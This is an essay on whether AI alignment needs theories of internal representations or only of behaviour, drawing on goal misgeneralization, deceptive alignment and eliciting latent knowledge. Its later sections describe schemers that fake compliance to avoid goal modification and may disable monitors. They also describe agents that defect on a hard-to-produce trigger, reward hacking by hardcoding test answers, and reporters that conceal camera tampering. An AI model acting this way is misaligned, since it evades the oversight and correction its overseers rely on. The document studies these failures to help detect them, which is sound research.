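# Theories of behaviour and theories of internal representation in deep learning: what AI alignment needs from each

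## What learning theory predicts and what alignment asks about

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind current chatbots, image generators and game-playing agents. Engineers choose a flexible mathematical function, called a neural network, and have a computer adjust it against examples until its outputs are good enough, without anyone writing out the rules it follows. Learning theorists look for mathematical statements about how well the resulting network will perform, such as how many mistakes it will make on new examples or how much making it larger will improve it. Researchers in AI alignment want to know whether an AI system pursues what its designers intended. Many of their questions concern the inside of the network, such as what goal it represents, what information it contains but leaves out of its outputs, and whether it computes how to mislead somebody. Researchers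 disagree about whether the usual kind of learning theory could ever answer these questions.

### Networks, losses and activations

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input (the pixels of an image, or the text so far) and θ is a list of adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The first layer of the network multiplies the input by some of the weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output, using its own weights, and the last layer produces the network's output. The numbers computed in between are called activations. Activations change with each input, even after training has fixed the weights. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information later layers use, for example that there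 is a wall ahead.

Training needs a loss, which is a number that measures how bad an output is. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. An average loss of 2 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.135. Training starts from random weights. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

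θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in this process. They consider complexity the obstacle to a theory. But recording the activations does not reveal what they represent.

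### Two examples of behaviour-level theory

A behaviour-level theory predicts a network's outputs or losses without referring to its internal variables. A representation-level theory would specify which internal representations a network learns and what follows from them. Some current theory already describes hidden representations, but the best-known results are about loss.

One of these is the generalization bound. A network could in principle memorise its training examples and fail on everything else, so a low training loss (the average over the examples that shaped the weights) proves little by itself. What matters is the test loss, the average over fresh examples. A generalization bound is a guarantee that the test loss exceeds the training loss by no more than a certain amount. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a short one. With probability at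 least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

Here h is the trained network, R(h) is its expected loss on fresh data, and R̂(h) is its training loss. The number of independent training examples is n, the difference between the best and worst possible loss on a single example is Δ, and the accepted probability that the guarantee fails is δ. P(h) is a prior, a weighting over possible functions that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. Wilson favours priors that give more weight to functions a computer can compress into a short file. With such a prior, log 1/P(h) is roughly the size of the compressed network.

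A hypothetical classifier has a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so Δ = 1, and it compresses to 10,000 bits. With a million training examples and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is about 0.06, so the error rate on fresh data is at most six percentage points above the training error. Four million examples would halve that margin.

The mathematics is harder for language models because successive tokens are not independent and the loss has no upper limit. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. In a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their bound adds about 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of about 2. Strictly, the bound applies to a compressed and slightly smoothed copy of the model. It is loose, but still well below the loss of about 11 nats from random guessing. They also find that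 the bound tightens as models grow.

The size of the compressed file depends on the weights, so the inside of the network does enter the formula, but only as a length. Two networks with equal training loss and equal file size get the same guarantee, whatever their activations represent.

The second example is the scaling law, an empirical regularity that engineers use to forecast the loss of a large model before paying to train it. Finzi and colleagues write it as

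L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the part of natural text that no model could predict. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from actual training runs. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier fitted a simpler version without the floor E, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their exponents as about 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. Doubling the number of weights therefore multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or 0.95. That is a cut of five per cent for twice the model.

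The scaling law leaves out how the network is built inside, which affects the loss surprisingly little. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compared networks of very different shapes with the same total number of weights, and their losses differed by only a few per cent. The loss of a network with 6 very wide layers was within 3 per cent of that of a network with 48 narrower layers. Two networks built so differently can hardly carry out the same steps in the same order, even though their losses are nearly the same.

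This is why Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a fitted power law does not identify the mechanism behind it. But explaining the law does not necessarily require studying the network's activations. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two measurable properties of text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer. From these it derives, with no free parameters, the exponent for the case where the amount of data limits performance. The prediction matched experiments with two families of language model on two collections of text. This result is encouraging for anyone who thinks behaviour-level theory can provide deep explanations, because it explains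 a property of trained networks using the statistics of their data.

Loss is an average over very many predictions, so it can hide differences between tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that loss can fall smoothly while performance on particular tasks improves, stalls or gets worse. The paper's remedy still uses only measures of behaviour: a separate network is trained to extrapolate a model's accuracy from its past accuracy and its token-by-token losses. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for the usual type of curve.

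The other limit is harder to remove through engineering. In a generalization bound, "fresh data" means data from the same source as the training data. Zhao says explicitly that the classical bounds do not address distribution shift, where a network receives inputs that differ systematically from those it saw in training. Alignment researchers worry a great deal about these out-of-distribution inputs, because a system in use will eventually encounter situations that its training did not cover.

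### Goals, latent knowledge and deception

A represented goal is an internal state that specifies an outcome and steers the choice of actions towards it. A delivery robot's stored address is a simple example, because changing the address changes where the robot drives. Nobody enters a goal into a trained network this way, so whether the network contains anything comparable is an empirical question.

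Not everyone uses the word "goal" in this way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, and does not require the model to represent the goal internally. A model's behaviour can therefore be consistent with several goals at once, because the same behaviour may count as success at several tasks. Some of the disagreement over whether behaviour reveals goals arises because writers use the word in these two different senses.

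Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and can use but does not report. Suppose that training on user ratings has made a chatbot strongly inclined to agree with people. A user uploads a photograph of a mushroom, says it is obviously edible, and asks the chatbot to confirm this, which it does. Given the same photograph without the user's claim, the chatbot identifies the mushroom as a poisonous species. It also had this information in the first conversation but did not report it.

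Deceptive computation is internal processing that selects an output because it will give someone a false belief. A model can give a false answer without deceiving, even if it could have given a true one. Three chatbots could, for different reasons, print the same sentence confirming that the mushroom is edible. The one in the example may simply have a habit of agreeing, with no step in its processing that concerns what the user will come to believe. A deceptive chatbot would have such a step, and would choose the answer because it would give the user a false belief. A third might never have learned to recognise the species.

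### The CoinRun agent

The cleanest experiment is about goals. It used CoinRun, a simple video game with an endless supply of software-generated levels, in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play the game from the pixels on the screen. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to increase a reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In all the training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. Trying to go right therefore earned the same reward as trying to reach the coin.

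The agent learned to reach the end of the level competently. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places the agent could reach, and the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It still ran and jumped as well as before, but it pursued the wrong target. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish the intended objective (the reward used in training) from the behavioural objective (the reward the agent appears to pursue).

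How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it is pursuing the coin. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A program that chose rightward moves at random got it 55.50 per cent of the time, because a player who keeps moving right reaches many coins by accident. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the 3.63-point difference.

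"Go right" is only a hypothesis about the agent. It might have learned to go to the wall, because the coin had always been beside one. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which favours "go right". Their training method also produces a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. So the part of the agent that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different proxies for the coin. It is not obvious which of the two, if either, should be called the agent's goal.

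Another game from the same paper shows how little the reward determines what an agent learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in the reward had favoured colour over shape.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent go after it far more reliably. This counts in favour of working on behaviour alone, because the fix required no knowledge of the network's internals. However, someone had to think of varying the coin's position. That is easy enough in a game with one coin, but harder in a system trained on much of the internet, because so many things happened to go together during training.

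To apply the generalization bound to the original agent, we can count each level as one example and a missed coin as a loss of 1. For new levels with the coin in its usual place, the bound applies equally to an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that goes right. It gives no number for levels with the coin moved, because those levels come from a different distribution. Shah and colleagues describe the general case as two settings of the weights that both do well in training but differ at test. The two settings have the same training loss, so which one training reaches depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others.

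None of this shows that behaviour-level theory must fail here. A stronger theory might correctly predict from the game, the network and the training method, without referring to activations, that the agent will run past a coin that someone has moved. The designers would then learn what they most urgently need to know about this agent. Would they also learn what goal the agent represents, or whether it represents one at all? And if the system were a chatbot, could such a theory establish what it knows but does not report, or whether it chose an answer in order to mislead?

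## The case that behaviour is enough

Perhaps the designers do not need answers to those further questions. If they can predict what the agent will do, they know what they have to fix, and asking what goal it "really" represents may add nothing. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. An AI system does harm only through its outputs, such as the text it prints, the code it runs and the movements it orders.
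2. Two systems that would give the same outputs in every situation would therefore do the same harm.
3. So the inside of a system matters for safety only as a means of predicting its outputs.
4. A theory that predicts outputs well enough therefore needs nothing else.

Someone who thinks behaviour is enough can still agree that internal processing causes the outputs, and can look at activations when that is the easiest way to predict them. But they hold that a fact about internal processing has no bearing on safety if it makes no difference to any prediction.

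"Every situation" in the second premise includes situations that nobody has tried. The three chatbots that confirmed the mushroom was edible printed the same sentence, but they would behave differently in other situations. If the user leaves out the claim that the mushroom is edible, the chatbot that never learned the species still cannot identify it. The chatbot with a habit of agreeing and the deceptive one are harder to tell apart, but the user could say, correctly, that the mushroom is poisonous. The chatbot with a habit of agreeing would agree, while the deceptive one might object in order to mislead the user. If two chatbots would behave the same in every situation, nobody could ever be worse off for using one rather than the other.

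### Dennett on goals as patterns

The four premises leave open whether the CoinRun agent has a goal, and someone could accept all four and stop using the word "goal". In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) offers a way to keep the word. He argues that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a pattern that they predict.

His test for a real pattern comes from data compression. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found that description. Listing every dot in a printed frame of 900 black and white dots, for example, takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars, "ten black, then ten white, and so on" is much shorter, even with a list of misprinted dots added. As the misprints multiply, that list grows until the description is no shorter than listing every dot.

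Dennett applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. This rule determines everything that happens. In principle, somebody could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could then predict its next move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. The observer could instead treat the configuration as a player that wants checkmate and work out a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means assuming that a system has certain beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what they make rational. The prediction can fail, since the program may play badly, but it saves an enormous amount of work.

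Dennett thinks beliefs are real enough as long as talk of beliefs keeps predicting behaviour as well as it does. He contrasts this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also appears as structures in the brain. Dennett thinks a system can follow a rule of thought without containing any statement of it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. He thinks beliefs still have causal effects. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the typeface does.

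On this account, the CoinRun agent has the goal of going right, because that short description predicts its moves in the altered levels and "get the coin" does not. The critic's estimates of future reward peaked in front of the wall, but the critic does not choose the agent's moves, so on this account its estimates are no reason to say that the agent wants the wall.

Dennett accepts that two observers may interpret the same person differently, each predict most of what she does, and each treat the misses as noise. They may even disagree about whether she will take her own life. Dennett argues that the outcome need not show which interpretation was better, because the observer who was wrong may be right in just as many of their other disagreements, and there may be no deeper fact to settle the matter. This should worry anyone who relies on his view for AI safety, because an interpretation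 that predicts most of a system's behaviour could still miss a catastrophe. A defender of the four premises can reply that "well enough" in the last premise must weight errors by the harm they do. That seems right, but it makes the standard much harder to meet.

Dennett says that predictions from the physical stance override those from other stances, including the intentional stance, wherever it is practical to make them. He supports the behaviour-first view of what a goal is, but he also accepts that a system's internals can be used to predict what it does.

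### Gul and Pesendorfer on evidence

A stricter version comes from economics. In the 2000s some economists began using brain data to criticise standard models of choice. Gul and Pesendorfer replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005; final version 2008) that brain data could not count for or against such models. They were defending revealed preference, in which saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means that she would choose tea if she could have either.

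Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, divide behaviourism into claims about evidence, content and method. The claim about evidence is that only people's choices may count for or against an economic theory. The claim about content is that a theory consists only of its implications for choice, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. The claim about method is that a theory should ideally describe all those choices by identifying what the person acts as if she were maximising.

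The main argument comes from Gul and Pesendorfer, whom Schipper quotes in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* (2009). If brain evidence leads an economist to a new theory, either the theory makes "novel behavioral predictions", which economists can test by observing choices, or it makes none, and the change is "vacuous". In their view, brain research may suggest a hypothesis, but it has no further role once the economist has worked out what the hypothesis implies for choices. Their example is risk aversion, roughly how much expected money a person will give up to avoid a gamble. They hold that no physical examination could find this quantity, because only choices reveal it.

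Gul and Pesendorfer were writing about people, but the same dilemma applies to neural networks. A researcher might find activations in the CoinRun agent that seem to represent the end wall, and conclude that the agent wants to reach it. If this conclusion implies that the agent will stop at a wall it could pass through, someone can test it by building such a level and watching the agent. If it implies nothing about what the agent will do in any situation, it is hard to see how it could help the designers.

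The restriction on evidence is the weakest part of the position. Dietrich and List point out that other sciences have repeatedly extended what they can observe, for example through better microscopes, and see no reason why economics should be the exception. Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) has a good example from finance. Stock-market returns are slightly predictable over the long run, and economists disagree about why. Some say that investors' aversion to risk changes over time, others that investors' expectations are not rational. The standard pricing equation is

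p = E[mx]

where p is the price, E stands for the expected value, m depends on what investors want and x on what they believe about future returns. Prices reveal only the combined effect of m and x, so no amount of price data can show which of the two has changed. A survey that asks investors what they expect might.

This is a serious objection to accepting only one kind of evidence, but it weakens the four premises much less. Noahpinion's reason for caring about survey answers is that they might predict price movements, which would let someone make money from them. Knowledge of the investors' minds is valuable here because it improves a forecast, as we would expect from the third premise.

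Dietrich and List also argue that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to learn how people lived. Someone who studies neural networks out of curiosity likewise wants to learn about more than the outputs they observe. But a safety engineer is concerned with the outputs themselves, because the engineer wants to know what the system will do to people.

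The argument's first premise is about harm that AI systems do, so it has no bearing on whether anyone could harm them. Schipper's own objection illustrates this limit. He imagines a black box that picks x when it could have had y. If choosing and faring well are the same thing, the box is better off with x, which seems absurd if we then discover that it contained only a machine. He shows that for any person's choices among a finite set of options, somebody could build a machine that chooses identically, so we cannot tell from choices alone whose welfare is at stake.

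### From rewarded behaviour to motivations

In alignment research, the most direct behaviour-level method is to change the training data, train again, and measure what the new system does on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Adding a few levels with a randomly placed coin was one such experiment. Work on emergent misalignment uses the same method, and there fine-tuning a chatbot on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Such experiments can relate training data to the trained system's behaviour without measuring activations.

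The behavioural approach looks best in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and made the wall passable, and found out what the agent would do in the cases they cared about without examining the network's internals. It would be odd to say they had missed the real question.

However, experiments on a finished system come late, and developers would like to know beforehand which motivations a training process is likely to produce. Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model for this purpose, and a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains how it works. The model concerns "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside an AI drives its choices, such as a desire for reward or a habit of flattering users. Training strengthens or weakens each pattern according to the actions it leads to.

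The analyst first draws a graph of causes and effects. It starts with the actions that a pattern leads the AI to take in training and traces their consequences. For example, an action may earn a reward, and training then reinforces whatever produced the action. One point on the graph represents the pattern still having influence when the AI is in use. The analyst then asks which patterns would do most, through their effect on the AI's actions in training, to bring about that result. The model predicts that the deployed AI will have those patterns.

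The post describes several kinds of pattern that would do well:

| Pattern | What it aims for | Why it survives training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence in deployment for its own sake, or something close to it such as reward | It pursues what training selects for |
| Schemer | A long-term goal, which could be almost anything | It wants influence later, so it does what training rewards now |
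| Kludge | A collection of narrower aims, such as flattering the user | These aims happened to earn reward in training |

Suppose that a coding AI is rewarded when a program passes a set of tests, and that the easiest way to pass is to write the expected answers into the program. All three patterns would produce this behaviour, so their training records would be identical. According to the post, however, they would behave differently in deployment. A schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it. A capable reward-seeker might find new ways to get its reward, including by manipulating people. A kludge is unlikely to pursue a new strategy competently, because its aims were tuned to the training tasks.

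This is behaviour-level reasoning in an important sense, since it starts from rewards and actions and uses no measurements of the network. But it relies on motivations and draws conclusions about them. The post distinguishes between motivations because they help predict what the AI will do in deployment. This fits the third premise well but is less helpful to anyone who hoped to do without internal states altogether.

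The model also cannot predict which pattern will emerge when training rewards several equally. That must depend on something else, perhaps the inductive biases of the training method. The post acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them, and this could turn out to be the main influence. According to the post, motivations are also likely to shift during deployment as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another, much as culture has shaped human motives that natural selection alone does not explain.

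Behavioural tests could also show which hypothesis is right, if someone could find the equivalent of moving the coin. *From personas to intentions* calls for evidence that can distinguish between competing hypotheses about motivation, and warns that training might improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its motivations. To separate a schemer from a reward-seeker, the test would probably have to convince the AI that it had a real chance of gaining power, which is much harder to stage than moving a coin.

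### Inputs that nobody has tested

An obvious objection to the second premise is that it is about every situation, and nobody can test every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so any set of tests covers practically none of them.

Defenders can reply that every science predicts new cases from limited observations. Physicists use a law to predict how a stone will fall without having dropped every stone. On this view, alignment needs a better theory of generalization, one that predicts behaviour on untried inputs from the training data, architecture and training method. The objection gives no reason to think that this theory must mention what the network represents. Looking inside the network would not remove the difficulty, because researchers can record activations only for the inputs they run.

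Schipper proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible machine, whether its choices satisfy a given set of axioms. Though this may look like a formal version of the objection, it gives no advantage to those who study a machine's internals, because the procedure in his proof already has a complete description of the machine. The proof also depends on machines that may run for ever, whereas a single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes.

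The reply is sound, but the theory it calls for does not yet exist. Simon and colleagues recount that classical learning theory gave clean guarantees for simple models, and that deep networks then generalized better than those guarantees could explain. The newer work they describe aims to predict the average case accurately rather than set strict limits on the worst case. That trade is sensible for many engineering purposes but less so for safety, because a system that gives a billion answers a day and goes badly wrong once in ten million will do so about a hundred times a day.

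It is also unclear that the better theory would be purely behavioural. Simon and colleagues think a good theory should leave out most of the detail, since a theory as complex as the network itself would be of little use. But they still expect it to describe the hidden representations, along with the training process and the final weights.

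## The case that internal representations must be known

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, and quite different internal processes can give the same outputs on every training example. People who think alignment needs a representation-level theory worry that these processes will give different outputs once the system is in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, starts from the same observation that engineers specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

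### Three agents with the same training record

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, whereas Dennett would look for a goal in the pattern of its behaviour.

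If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, there are two objectives to keep apart. The base objective is the reward or loss that the engineers chose. The mesa-objective is the one the network uses to choose between its own plans, so it is a kind of represented goal. Hubinger and colleagues relate the two like this:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

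Here θ is the network's weights, π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), E is an average over situations, and argmax picks whatever gives the highest value. The first equation describes training, which picks the weights whose policy does best by the engineers' objective. The second describes a network that follows the policy that does best by its own objective, the mesa-objective. Real training is less thorough, but the equations show that the mesa-objective affects training only through the policy, so training cannot distinguish two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions.

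Suppose engineers reward an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn the same reward. So will a third agent that wants to reach a certain corner of the maze but goes to the doors because it predicts that training would otherwise change its goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this last case deceptive alignment, and the third agent is a schemer in the terms of the behavioral selection model.

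These agents differ in what their search uses to score plans. The first agent scores a plan by whether it reaches a door. The second scores it by colour, and may have no representation of doors. The third represents doors, but only in its world model, as part of its information about what training rewards. It scores plans by whether they eventually get it to the corner. If an intervention could make the third agent represent training as finished, it would head for the corner, but the same intervention would not change the first agent's behaviour. A probe that only found information about doors in the activations could not distinguish the first agent from the third. A useful theory would also have to explain how each agent uses that information.

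An agent may go along with training in this way to keep its goal from being changed. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can change it after each of the first two runs but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, training gives it the goal of reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the remaining three.

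This works only if the agent cares about later runs, has a model of what training rewards, and expects the threat of being changed to end. Hubinger and colleagues do not know how often training would produce such an agent, and they describe their analysis as speculative. But if training did produce one, further training might do little to correct its goal, because once the agent complies fully, its goal hardly affects its outputs.

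Richer training data would not always help either. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward is for the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, since the reward arrives only when the lamp lights up. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp on will both press the button as often as they can. Training therefore does not favour the agent with the right objective, even though the data contain enough information to identify that objective.

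### The diamond and the camera

The same problem arises for latent knowledge, even if the AI has no goals. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main part is a predictor, a network that takes a video of the vault so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos and prefer plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

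Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture of it on its pedestal. The predicted video would look perfect. But the predictor presumably had to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly. The predictor therefore contains information that would change people's minds about the plan.

The natural remedy would be to attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Engineers can only train it on cases where people know the answer, and they have to hope that it will also answer honestly in the others. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what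 a person would believe after seeing the plan and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Can people tell? | Direct translator: is the diamond in the room? | Human simulator: is the diamond in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera, then takes it | Yes | No | No |
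| A thief feeds the camera a flawless false picture, then takes it | No | No | Yes |

The first three rows could all appear in the training data, and the two reporters have the same loss on them. The last row is the one that matters for safety. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to this problem, compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. If the videos are identical, the human simulator gives the same answer in both. When labellers make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator copies them and so gets a lower loss than the honest reporter.

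Better data would help up to a point. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that fools everyone watching, and then label the case correctly. Training on such cases would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but it might produce one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would do well in training and still give the wrong answer when a more capable AI used a trick based on physics that no human understands.

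Christiano and colleagues also consider labellers with AI assistants, and again describe a reporter that would pass training and fail later. They apply a demanding standard, rejecting a method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that correct answers in every case people can check do not guarantee honest answers in the rest, but not that such training would usually go wrong.

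Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome imperfect feedback through training alone in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which uses the two reporters to explain the problem. They gave a language model one-digit sums with a user's proposed answer and asked whether the answer was right. The reward partly favoured agreeing with the user, even when the user was wrong. During training, each prompt included a label indicating how easily the evaluator could be swayed. Afterwards, the researchers used a label that had never appeared in training, describing an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

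On average the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent after ordinary training. However, the result varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the label, while the other three stayed sycophantic. So training can influence what a model does beyond the feedback it received, but the data and method did not determine which runs would succeed. The three failures may have learned less, so the experiment is not a clean case of two solutions that fit the data equally well. The task is also much easier than the vault, because anyone can check a one-digit sum.

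### Which solution training favours

The argument applies beyond mazes and diamonds. As in CoinRun, two solutions can look the same in training and behave differently elsewhere. A theory based only on training outputs and losses cannot distinguish between them without a further claim about which solution training tends to find.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with equal training performance generalise differently because their internal algorithms and representations differ. They want a theory that links data to internal structure, and internal structure to behaviour. Their best example of the first link comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. It concerns Bayesian learning, an idealised process that gives every possible setting of the weights a probability based on a prior and on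 how well that setting fits the data.

Let U be a region of weight settings around a simple but misaligned solution, and V a region around a more complex, aligned one. With n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the theory gives

log [p(U)/p(V)] ≈ n[ℓ(V) − ℓ(U)] + [λ(V) − λ(U)] log n

where p is the probability of a region, ℓ is the average loss of its solution, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex the solution is. When the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the simpler solution wins.

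Learning can favour the simpler solution even if it fits the data slightly worse. As an invented example, suppose the aligned solution has a loss 0.001 lower and a λ 10 higher than the misaligned one. With 10,000 examples, the better fit contributes 10 in favour of the aligned solution and the complexity term contributes about 92 against it. The aligned solution becomes the favoured one only after about 117,000 examples. A designer who stopped before then would probably get the misaligned solution, even though the aligned one fits the data better.

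It is unclear how far this applies to real networks, because gradient descent might not find the solutions that Bayesian learning prefers. Someone also has to specify which solution is aligned, because λ, like the file size in a generalization bound, measures how complicated a solution is, not what it represents.

A defender of behaviour-level theory could object that we can rank functions by simplicity without mentioning activations. In the maze, perhaps "go to the red thing" is a simpler rule than "go to the door". The general argument allows this, because the claim it requires about what training favours could be about input-output functions.

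The vault is harder to handle in this way. Christiano and colleagues point out that whether the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator depends on how the predictor represents the room. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to look up what the predictor has worked out and translate it. Translation is easy if the predictor represents the room in terms of people and diamonds. If it represents the room as an enormous number of particles, the translator may have to be more complicated than a model of a human observer. We therefore cannot tell which reporter is simpler without knowing something about the predictor's representations. This seems to me the best argument in the case, because here a prediction about behaviour depends on a fact about representation.

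### The input on which they differ

Someone who thinks behaviour is enough can reply that these models, like the three chatbots in the mushroom example, would behave differently from one another in some situation. If we painted the doors blue and scattered some red objects around the maze, the first two agents would go to different places. So they can accept all the examples and say that each one describes an output we need to predict.

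This reply is correct but incomplete. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the harm from deceptive alignment becomes visible only when the model stops complying. It is still disputed whether anyone can find an input that makes the model stop complying, or predict what the model will do on it, before the model receives it in use.

Some inputs are very hard to produce in a test. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that waits until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody can factor with current methods. Checking the factors takes a single multiplication, so the agent could easily recognise the signal, but the testers could not create it. More ordinary signals might also work, such as the agent having more memories than it could have built up during training.

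In the vault example, testers could run exactly the case in which the human simulator answers wrongly and still record a pass. The simulator says that the diamond is safe, which agrees with the video and with what everyone watching believes. To catch the error, the testers would need some other way of knowing that the diamond was gone.

Testers may also have to rule out a great many alternative objectives. Hubinger and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that training reaches objectives with shorter descriptions more easily. If the intended objective takes 20 bits to describe, there are about a million shorter descriptions, and if it takes 40 bits, there are about a trillion. Human values presumably take far more than 40 bits. One well-chosen test can eliminate many alternatives at once, so testers would not necessarily need a separate test for each, but they would need to know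 which differences to test for.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that finite behavioural tests cannot determine a model's alignment if the model can recognise tests and another possible model would behave identically in them but differently elsewhere.

An agent that hides its goal has difficulties too. It may mistake a test for real use and reveal itself. Hubinger and colleagues show that if it cannot tell the two apart, its best strategy may be to pursue its own goal at random some of the time, which gives testers a chance of catching it.

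Looking inside a network is attractive mainly because it could give an earlier warning. The third agent would already have its goal during training, while it was still going to the doors like the others. Researchers who could identify that goal would not have to wait for the agent to act on it. But they would have to recognise it among everything else the network computes, and Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for failures of this kind.

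## The case for several levels of theory

Researchers need an idea, drawn from behaviour, of what a goal is before they can recognise one in a network's activations. A pattern of activations in the maze agent counts as the goal of reaching the corner only because it helps determine where the agent goes. Some researchers therefore treat behaviour and representation as two levels of description of the same system. Each level has its own questions, and a good answer at one level does not replace an answer at the other.

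### Marr's three levels

Most versions of this view go back to David Marr, who studied vision in people and machines. He began by trying to explain the brain through its cells, and in 1969 he published a theory of how the cerebellum learns movements. It disappointed him, because even a correct theory of this kind would not show how to program a mechanical arm. He thought the study of single cells had the same weakness. Finding a cell that fires only when a person's grandmother comes into view would establish that the cell exists, but not why the brain has it or how to build one. Similarly, someone can find a feature in a neural network without learning why the network has it or how to build one.

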